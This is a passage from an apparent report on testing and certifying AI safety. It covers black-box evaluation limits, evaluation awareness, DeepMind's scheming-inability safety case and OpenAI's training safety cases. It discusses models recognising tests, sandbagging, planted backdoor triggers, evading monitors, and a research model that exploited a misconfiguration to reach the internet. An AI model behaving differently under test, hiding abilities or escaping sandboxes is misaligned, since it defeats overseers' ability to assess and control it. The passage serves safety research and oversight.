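Testers can estimate a failure rate from targeted tests by importance sampling, which means making suspicious inputs more common than they really are and then correcting for it. Suppose heavy rain at dusk occurs on one journey in 1,000, and the testers of a driving system include it in half of their 10,000 simulated journeys, which gives them 5,000 such journeys instead of about ten. If the car fails on 50 of them, each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure, because the testers made the condition 500 times as common. The condition then contributes 50/10,000 × 1/500, or one in 100,000, to the failure probability. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the one-in-1,000 figure, and the testers had to identify heavy rain at dusk as a condition to test beforehand.

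In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the method to the randomness in a language model's answers. They first sent each of 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For another open model, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

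These figures depend heavily on the test oracle, which was another model. With 10,000 answers per request, an oracle that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer.

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activations, which made harmful answers more likely. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate a harm probability of about one in 10,000, whereas only about one in 20 ordinary sampling runs of that size would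 produce at least one harmful answer.

This method goes beyond behavioural testing because it requires access to the model's internals. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of failure, the samples will usually miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. The result also applies to only one prompt at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change a prompt's harm probability by several orders of magnitude.

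### Does coverage predict faults?

When tests of an ordinary program never run some line of code, engineers know where to look next. Researchers hoped for a similar warning from neural networks. According to *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), the DeepXplore project introduced neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a neuron, one of the network's computing units, as covered if at least one test activates it. Some later measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and require a test in every section. Others adapt a rule for airborne software that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself.

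Basic neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring it close to 100%, and that testers can still find new corner cases after that. Tests may activate every neuron at some point without producing the combination of activations that causes a failure.

The finer measures have not done well either. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes an experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Some images were adversarial, meaning a program had altered them slightly to make the network misclassify them. For a measure adapted from the airborne rule, the correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of the inputs testers want to find. This was a small experiment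 with one network and one method of attack.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on natural images with four datasets and five networks. Many images are misclassified for the same reason, so they grouped images with similar features and mistakes and counted each group as one fault. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults a test set revealed. Some earlier studies had found a positive correlation, but only when the test sets included adversarial images.

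They attribute the failure to code coverage's assumption that inputs that run through the same code will either all fail or all pass. Adversarial images break this assumption, because a network can give different answers to two images that look almost the same.

Diversity among the inputs was a better guide to finding faults than coverage. Aghababaeyan and colleagues passed each image through a separate image-recognition network, which turned it into a list of numbers describing features such as shapes and colours. They treated the lists as arrows in a many-dimensional space and measured the volume the arrows spanned. An image nearly identical to one already in the set adds almost no volume. Test sets that spanned more volume revealed more faults, and the calculation needed no access to the network under test. The diversity measure and the fault count both rely on image features, so the method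 may account for part of this association.

Varying the inputs is sensible anyway, but it only helps with features that somebody has recorded. These experiments also used image classifiers, so they don't show whether a measure of coverage could predict faults in a language model.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, sees no failure, and expects a million prompts in service. The 3/n limit allows up to 3,000 failures in service. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same prompts by measuring how close each one came to a failure. A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so each prompt has an elicitation probability, the probability that one answer will show a specified bad behaviour. A prompt that received a safe answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000.

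The more prompts a model receives, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. To forecast this growth, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It allows three standard shapes for the upper end of a distribution. If the scores follow the one called Gumbel, the highest of them lie close to a straight line:

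ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to prompts rarer than any in the test. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has halved, and on this line it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt is 10^-2 in 10,000 prompts, 10^-1 in 100,000, and about 0.3 in a million. The developer could expect a prompt that often produces the bad behaviour, even though the behaviour never appeared in the test.

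Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results from much larger samples. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

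| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one bad answer, forecast from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, but a minority of very bad forecasts raises the average. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, the figure was 86%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. Those made with the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for those made with the normal distribution.

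Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The researchers also forecast whether a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. In the cases where no tested prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not, the line had a much smaller advantage over the simpler method, with an average error of 0.14 in probability compared with 0.18.

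The forecasts can also guide a search. Jones and colleagues considered a red team with a fixed budget that could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Across 223 combinations of budget and price, choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. The forecast's accuracy was 79% when the two choices differed by more than a factor of 100.

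All of this assumes that test and service prompts come from the same distribution, and that users do not adapt their prompts to the model's answers. The test must also be large enough for its top ten scores to lie on the straight part of the curve. The largest sample was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The researchers expect the line to extend to billions of prompts but did not check because it would cost too much.

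Testers must also specify the bad behaviour in advance, and prompts outside the trigger set must show some trace of it. A maintenance mode in a learned system might leave no trace. If the elicitation probability is 0 until a particular combination of inputs occurs and 1 afterwards, the ten highest scores contain no information about that combination.

### Faults that leave no trace

In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves limits for faults of this kind. The unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one on every input outside its trigger set, so a tester who sees only outputs cannot tell the two apart until a test input falls in that set. Let m be the number of tests, e the probability that a test input is in the trigger set, and d the probability that an input in service is. The loss gap L is the difference in average harm between inputs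 inside and outside the set, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A passive tester draws m independent inputs from a fixed test distribution. They all miss the trigger set with probability (1 − e)^m. The tester then has exactly the same evidence about the safe model and the unsafe one, although their risks in service differ by at least dL. No single estimate can be close to both. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models the average error in the estimated risk is at least

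(dL/4)(1 − e)^m

This bound is cautious, because if the tests revealed nothing, an estimate would be wrong by at least dL/2 on average over the two models, twice what the formula gives. The passive tester needs about ln(1/h)/e tests to hit the trigger set with probability 1 − h. With h = 0.05 that is about 3/e, which is the 3/n limit solved for n.

An adaptive tester may choose any input and can use the earlier outputs to decide what to try next. For this tester Srivastava scatters the trigger set at random over all possible inputs, so that each new input has probability e of hitting it however the tester chooses. The average error, for the worst model in the class, is then at least

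(eL/4)(1 − me)

Suppose e is one in a million, d is 0.1, L is 1 and the tester runs 100,000 tests:

passive: 0.025 × (1 − 10^-6)^100,000 ≈ 0.025 × 0.905 ≈ 0.023

adaptive: 0.00000025 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.0000002

The passive tester has a 90% chance of missing the trigger set and would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of hitting it. The true risk differs by 0.1 between the two models, and the passive tester's estimate is wrong by at least 0.023 on average. The corresponding lower bound for the adaptive tester is about 100,000 times smaller.

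The passive bound is large because of the gap between e and d. Srivastava gives the example of a car whose test data contains hardly any snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on almost every trip. This is the mismatch δ from the previous section. A tester who thinks of snow can add snowy scenes until e is as large as d, so the passive bound is a reason to target tests as well as a limit on testing. A system that could recognise tests would also create a large gap, and that gap would be harder to close.

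The adaptive bound holds for any search strategy, but it does not include d. A trigger set scattered at random has an average probability of e under every distribution, including the one in service. Srivastava acknowledges this and says that d can then be much larger than e only with privileged knowledge of the deployment. In the worked example, at most one in 100,000 of the possible trigger sets could have a probability of 0.1 or more in service, because otherwise the average would exceed one in a million. A fault hidden in this way is almost certain to be rare in use as well, though it may still matter for a model that answers a billion requests a day.

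Srivastava uses cryptography to obtain the large gap. Under standard but unproven assumptions, there are models that fail on every input they receive in service, yet no efficient tester who sees only outputs and lacks a secret key can do noticeably better than guessing at whether such a model is unsafe. Someone must hold the key and use it to prepare those inputs, so the theorem fits sabotage better than faults that arise accidentally in training.

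The preprint's extension to triggers that change behaviour only partly is inconsistent, because its adaptive bound falls to zero in the one case where it should equal the main result. The main bounds do not depend on that extension. Srivastava also proves that testers who can look inside the model face a different and weaker limit.

### Checking every input at once

A program that analysed the network itself might check a requirement for all inputs without sampling them. The preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) explains why no such program can work for every network. It is about alignment, meaning that a system behaves as people intend, but the argument also covers other requirements on a system's outputs.

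For feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, the check is NP-hard. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, the time any general method needs for the worst networks grows faster than any fixed power of their size. For architectures that can carry out any computation a computer can, the check is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that the undecidability result does not strictly apply to today's language models, because they have limited context windows and finite numerical precision. For these models, the relevant obstacle is NP-hardness.

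Agarwal combines these older results with a limit on sampling. A checker can do any two of the following, but not all three: always reject bad systems, always accept good ones, and finish in a reasonable time. To illustrate the trade-off, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. A fast checker that never wrongly approves a region could certify 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. An inconclusive result does not show that the network fails there, because the checker uses rough bounds on the output.

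The preprint's main example of the sampling limit is less convincing because it leaves out the advantage of having a precise specification. A system outputs 1 for every number above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and θ is required to be at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only between those two numbers, so tests elsewhere cannot tell them apart. But a tester who knows the requirement would try 0.05, and that single test separates them. Agarwal's formal bound avoids this problem by setting the limit on θ after the tester has chosen the tests, in a gap between them.

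Other hardness results also concern perfection. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves that checking for perfect safety is hard in a similar sense, and that it stays hard if the checker tolerates an error rate below the smallest nonzero rate the system could have. For a system with 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, that smallest rate is about one in 10^30, far below the one in 10,000 that SIL 4 tolerates. These theorems therefore rule out a general and efficient way to show that the trigger set is empty, but they don't rule out using statistics to show that it is improbable.

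### Faults that ordinary training produces

A worst-case theorem shows that some network is hard to check, but the networks developers train may be easier. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses such theorems to argue against general guarantees, but accepts that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Srivastava likewise says that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain traceless triggers. The experiments with language models offer some support for the idea that trained networks are easier to check, since harmful behaviour often appeared at low probability on prompts that usually received safe answers. But the researchers knew which behaviour to look for, so the experiments provide little evidence about faults that nobody has thought of.

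*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a deliberately planted fault is detectable in principle. It describes a game in which an attacker chooses a function, which stands for the clean model, and a distribution of inputs. One input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker makes an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean function on inputs with a total probability of at most e. A defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can see the function's complete description.

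With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if e is much smaller than 1/V. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label yes or no in every possible combination.

The defender's winning method is to learn new functions from small random samples of the given function's answers. Few samples will contain an input on which the altered function differs from the clean one, so most of the new functions will give the clean answer on the trigger. The defender rejects an input if most of the new functions disagree with the given function on it. Unlike with random testing, rarer faults are easier to detect this way. But V may be in the billions for a network with billions of weights, and the guarantee would then cover only faults with a probability far below one in a billion.

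With realistic computing power, whether searching for faults does better than random testing depends on the kind of function. If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, the defender can also detect planted faults in it efficiently. Small decision trees, for example, reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input leads through an unusually long series. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general logic circuits of moderate size, because the attacker can scramble the altered circuit so thoroughly that reading it does not help the defender.

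Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this scrambled construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a looser sense, with a mechanism that is hard to read even though nobody tried to hide it. Their defender also has an advantage over someone who tests a model before release, because the defender can read the whole model and only has to judge one input as it arrives. They chose this setting because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can plant undetectable faults if the defender must judge the model without a particular input.

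The game also requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Training has no such restriction, and the triggers of an ordinary fault depend on the architecture and the training data. However, a developer can record the entire training process, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that this record might be enough to find a trigger even in an obscure network.

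## What if the system can tell it is being tested?

The limits from passed tests hold only if the tests resemble use. This is easy to arrange for a thermostat, which responds only to temperature. A language model responds to a whole text, which often contains clues about where it came from. Real users make typing errors, change their minds and react to the last answer, while test questions tend to look planned. If a model's behaviour depends on such clues, it may behave differently in use than it did in tests. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

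A system may behave differently when nothing suggests it is being tested, much as a program may have a maintenance mode that never appears in its logs. To observe that behaviour, testers have to remove every clue that a test is under way, including clues they have not noticed. The difference could arise by accident, without the model intending it, for instance if training rewarded careful behaviour mostly in examples that happened to look like tests.

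Some simple arithmetic shows how much this weakens the usual limit. Suppose certain clues switch a model into the behaviour it shows in tests, and say that the model takes an input for a test when they do. Let a be the share of test inputs that it takes for real use, and b the share of real inputs that it takes for real use. If it fails with probability q on anything it takes for real use, and never fails otherwise, then

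failure rate in tests = aq

failure rate in use = bq

After n clean tests, aq is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, so the limit on the failure rate in use is

(b/a) × 3/n

If the model is as likely to take a test for real use as it is a real request, 3,000 clean tests still support a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in use. If it takes only 5% of tests for real use, but 90% of real requests, the limit is 18 times higher, at 1.8%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean tests limits the failure rate in use. Testers know exactly how many tests they ran, but they have no direct way to measure how often the model takes a test for real use.

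Recognising a test doesn't distort the result if the model then behaves as it would have anyway. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model's capability to recognise tests from its propensity to consider whether it is in one and act on the answer. The paper also points out that recognition can make a model's behaviour look either better or worse than it otherwise would. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge that the task is a test to cheat.

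### How well models recognise tests

According to Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

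Li and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. They used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have emerged naturally, and calculated the share of answers that pointed to a test. All 12 models told tests from real use much better than chance, with scores from 0.76 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

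These scores depend on the method. Questions that worked well for one model were close to useless for another, so the researchers chose a separate set for each. Ratings also depended on who wrote the transcript. In one experiment, all six models rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. The mix of material may also have helped the models, because 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones. A judge that called every chat a test and everything else real use would score about 0.60, which is better than guessing but well short of 0.76, so the mix alone cannot explain the result.

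We can't get a or b even from a score of 0.89, because the models were asked directly about a finished transcript, and a model in the middle of a task may never consider the question. Better evidence about spontaneous recognition comes from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Li and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation company Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds on recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of them.

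*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that some internal activations distinguish tests from real use in all six open models it examined. In other experiments that Li and colleagues cite, researchers altered such activations and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed, so recognising a test affects behaviour in at least some models.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside organisation declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. It considered its own evaluations unreliable because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested. This decision seems right when a may be close to zero, but it leaves the developer with no independent assessment.

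### What success and failure can certify

Evaluators have known for years that tests establish what a model can do more firmly than what it cannot. A model that writes a working program has shown that it can. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or it may not have used an ability it has. The preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) expresses this asymmetry mathematically.

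Mahran describes every agent, whether a model or an evaluator, by the inputs it can tell apart. Two inputs s and s′ belong to the same group for agent A if they produce the same perception in it:

P_A(s) = P_A(s′)

Inputs that A cannot tell apart form a group, and A must respond in the same way to every input in a group. These groups partition the set of all inputs, and an agent that is better at telling inputs apart divides them more finely.

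Suppose a model cannot distinguish an X-ray with a faint fracture from one without. It will give the same answer to both, so one answer will be wrong. A tester who tries both images and knows the correct answers will find the error. If the model answers both correctly, that proves it can tell the two images apart.

Mahran also considers a model that makes at least every distinction its evaluator makes, and proves that some rule for choosing answers would make it look to that evaluator exactly like a less discerning model. Poor answers could therefore come from a model that cannot make the relevant distinction or from one that can. An evaluator can infer from failure that the ability is missing only by assuming that the model cooperates, which Mahran defines as passing whenever its powers of discrimination allow. Passing shows that the model has at least the ability tested, even without this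 assumption.

This limit comes from the evaluator, so more ingenious questions do not remove it. Mahran shows this with an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. No other test that the same evaluator can grade certifies more about the distinctions a model draws than this one does. A machine that copies its input would pass, so the theory is about discrimination, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence.

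The theorem proves that a suitable rule exists, but not that any present model could find or follow it, and it gives no probability that one would. It also assumes that the model carries nothing over from one test to the next. An assessor could therefore accept the theorem and still think, on other grounds, that a particular model almost certainly performed as well as it could.

How much the asymmetry matters depends on whether the safety argument has to show that an ability is present or absent. Engineers assessing a pedestrian detector want to show that it can detect pedestrians, and correct detections are direct evidence of this. A developer who argues that a model is too limited to cause harm has to show that it lacks an ability. Mahran concludes that a safety case which argues this from behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperates with the tests.

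### DeepMind's argument from inability

Phuong and colleagues made an argument of this kind in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This approach does not require proof that the model's aims are good, because even a badly misaligned model would be safe if it lacked the abilities to do damage unnoticed.

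Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe DeepMind's argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind first claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most capable humans, and at least basic situational awareness. It set the bar for stealth that high because ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. Situational awareness meant that the model knows facts about itself and its deployment, can use them and seeks out more. DeepMind then claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, which would mean that it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

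The evidence for the second step came from proxy tasks, which stand in for what a scheming model would have to do. Five tests measured stealth. One checked whether the model could cover up an action from start to finish, and another whether it could get prohibited content past an automated monitor. A third, a longer game-like task, required strategic rule-breaking. The other two concerned patterns of oversight and influence over a person's decisions. DeepMind compared the model's performance with that of a few people.

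Eleven further tasks tested situational awareness. The model worked as an agent on a Linux computer, and in nine tasks it could succeed only by realising that it had to change a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool or information in log files. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests as a whole and failed the awareness tests by DeepMind's criteria. In DeepMind's tests of influence over decisions, however, current models could sway people undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

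Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, its thresholds for dangerous abilities, in deceptive alignment or three other areas of risk. But the model showed some ability in all four areas.

Li and colleagues later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro too. It scored 0.76, the joint lowest of the 12 models but still far above chance. Recognising tests is a form of situational awareness that DeepMind's eleven tasks did not measure. The result shows that a model can fail those tasks and still have other kinds of situational awareness. It doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro used its ability to recognise tests during those tasks, or that it underperformed on them.

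### Six reviewers and a missing system

Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months of work. They contacted DeepMind to clarify the main claim before they started, and let it comment on a draft near the end.

The review used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and examining safety cases. Reviewers go through a case step by step and search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step if correct. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield was one of the six reviewers, so the review was also a demonstration of his own method.

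The reviewers judged DeepMind's tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without an ability fails a set of tests 95% of the time and a model with the ability fails 10% of the time. After a failure, an assessor who started with even odds should be about 90% sure that the ability is absent. If a model with the ability might also hold back, and so fails 80% of the time, the assessor should be only about 54% sure. The reviewers considered such probabilities too subjective to publish, so they gave their verdicts in words.

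| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

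The reviewers thought that only the cover-up and monitor tests provided much evidence about stealth. A model could fail the strategic task because it planned badly, and the test of influence over decisions measured persuasion more than stealth. Since nine of the eleven awareness tasks depended on the same insight, the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Every task also ran in a single session, so the tests would miss awareness that built up across sessions through stored memory.

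DeepMind had acknowledged that sandbagging or evaluation awareness might explain the poor results. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had not tried to prevent either or examined how much they could affect its conclusion. They also listed the lack of proof that no sandbagging occurred as a gap in the case. If Mahran is right, no behavioural test could supply that proof, so more tests of the same kind would not close the gap. The reviewers drew the same general lesson from other safety-critical industries, which do not accept black-box tests alone as sufficient for a decision of this importance.

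The reviewers also objected to what DeepMind had tested. The paper had no system model, which is a description of all the parts that together determine whether harm occurs. The reviewers drew up their own, with eleven components, including the people who assign and review work, the model's memory, its tools, the access controls and the monitors. DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of the eleven, the language model. A poorly designed deployment could give the model information it would otherwise have to discover, or let it combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. In either case, the model might need less ability to cause harm than DeepMind assumed in its tests.

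A hazard analysis was also largely missing. DeepMind had described three threats in prose: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers expected a hazard log that listed causes, consequences and severity, an argument that the list was complete, and a numerical target for the remaining risk. The paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees.

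The reviewers also challenged the premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. These are imperfect counterexamples to a claim about scheming, because both were accidents and Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single bad change can pass ordinary controls and cause severe harm, and someone who intended harm might need only one such change.

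DeepMind made much of this criticism possible. Its paper already contained about half of the defeaters that Barrett and colleagues listed. They praised the case for its clear structure and thoughtful evaluations, and DeepMind for releasing those evaluations openly. They also found the case more explicit about its weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had informed a decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only exploratory research. The model's documentation cited the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers nevertheless applied the standard for a release decision. If DeepMind meant the paper as research, the missing hazard log is a much less serious fault. Barrett and colleagues themselves attributed the gaps to the state of the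 field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration, and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. That month, OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a research model had exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet.

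The proposal asks for evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main requirements. Developers should check the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in them. They should attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments where models run, and fix the gaps they find. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A live monitoring system should detect misaligned actions and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

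Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and should set "blocking thresholds" for this recognition. These thresholds depend on accurate measurement, and developers who count remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning will miss recognition that the model does not mention. OpenAI tries to keep this reasoning informative by requiring that it be hidden from the automated graders that award rewards.

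Some of OpenAI's requirements concern the organisation. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 卜 reports that someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and that the training team must answer it. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run, and auditors must have enough access to verify the case's claims. Barrett and colleagues had asked for this sort of evidence, arguing that test results alone cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. But the Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They also leave out the deployment decisions that the DeepMind review was about.

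OpenAI resumed this training on 1 October, according to Singh. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on security and sandboxes.

A sandbox is ordinary software, so engineers can read its code and configuration, and it does not respond to signs of a test. OpenAI tests its sandboxes partly by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. To conclude from a failed attempt that the models cannot escape, OpenAI must assume that they did their best, which is again the assumption of cooperation. Outside testers can provide a partial check. Singh reports that in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's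 internal system.

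## How is a safety function specified without a design document?

Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. "A person travelling on foot" is accurate, but it doesn't help a tester decide whether the grey shape beside a bus stop in a photograph is a person. The training images can't replace a specification, because they cover only the cases someone has sampled. Salay and Czarnecki also deny that training can count as verification. Training adjusts the network until it agrees with its examples, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the network is right.

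Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggested in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that functions such as pedestrian detection may be "inherently unspecifiable". Engineers can still write "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard, and they can describe in detail which images to collect. But they can't write the document in between, which would have to give a rule for deciding which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian.

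### Rules that settle some of the cases

Engineers can write part of that rule. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a shape with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is almost certainly a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair doesn't fit this description, so the description can identify some pedestrians but can't rule anything out. A height limit can rule things out, because anything over eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian. The limit was nine feet in the 2017 paper, so even this simple rule depends on a number someone had to choose.

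Other partial rules concern changes that should make no difference. Let F be the classifier, I an image, and g a change such as moving the whole scene one pixel to the right or adding snow. The rule is then

F(g(I)) = F(I)

A rule that the answer must not change when the scene moves by one pixel gives testers a limited test oracle. If the answer does change, one of the two answers must be wrong, and testers can know this without labelling the image. However, a network that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies every rule of this form.

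Partial rules also have what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem. The description of a standing pedestrian uses the terms "leg", "arm" and "head", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a jointed wire-frame model of the body as a specification that a program can compare with an image, but developers still train part of such a model on examples.

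Engineers can sometimes avoid a concept that is hard to specify. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to ask, before using machine learning, whether an ordinary program could do the job. "Detect all pedestrians within ten metres" has no complete specification, but "detect all obstacles within ten metres" does, and radar or laser sensors with conventional signal processing can meet it. The second requirement is stricter, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. Detecting obstacles is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not for one that must choose which of two obstacles to hit. A car that brakes hard for every obstacle may also endanger its own passengers.

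### From a hazard to a detection rate

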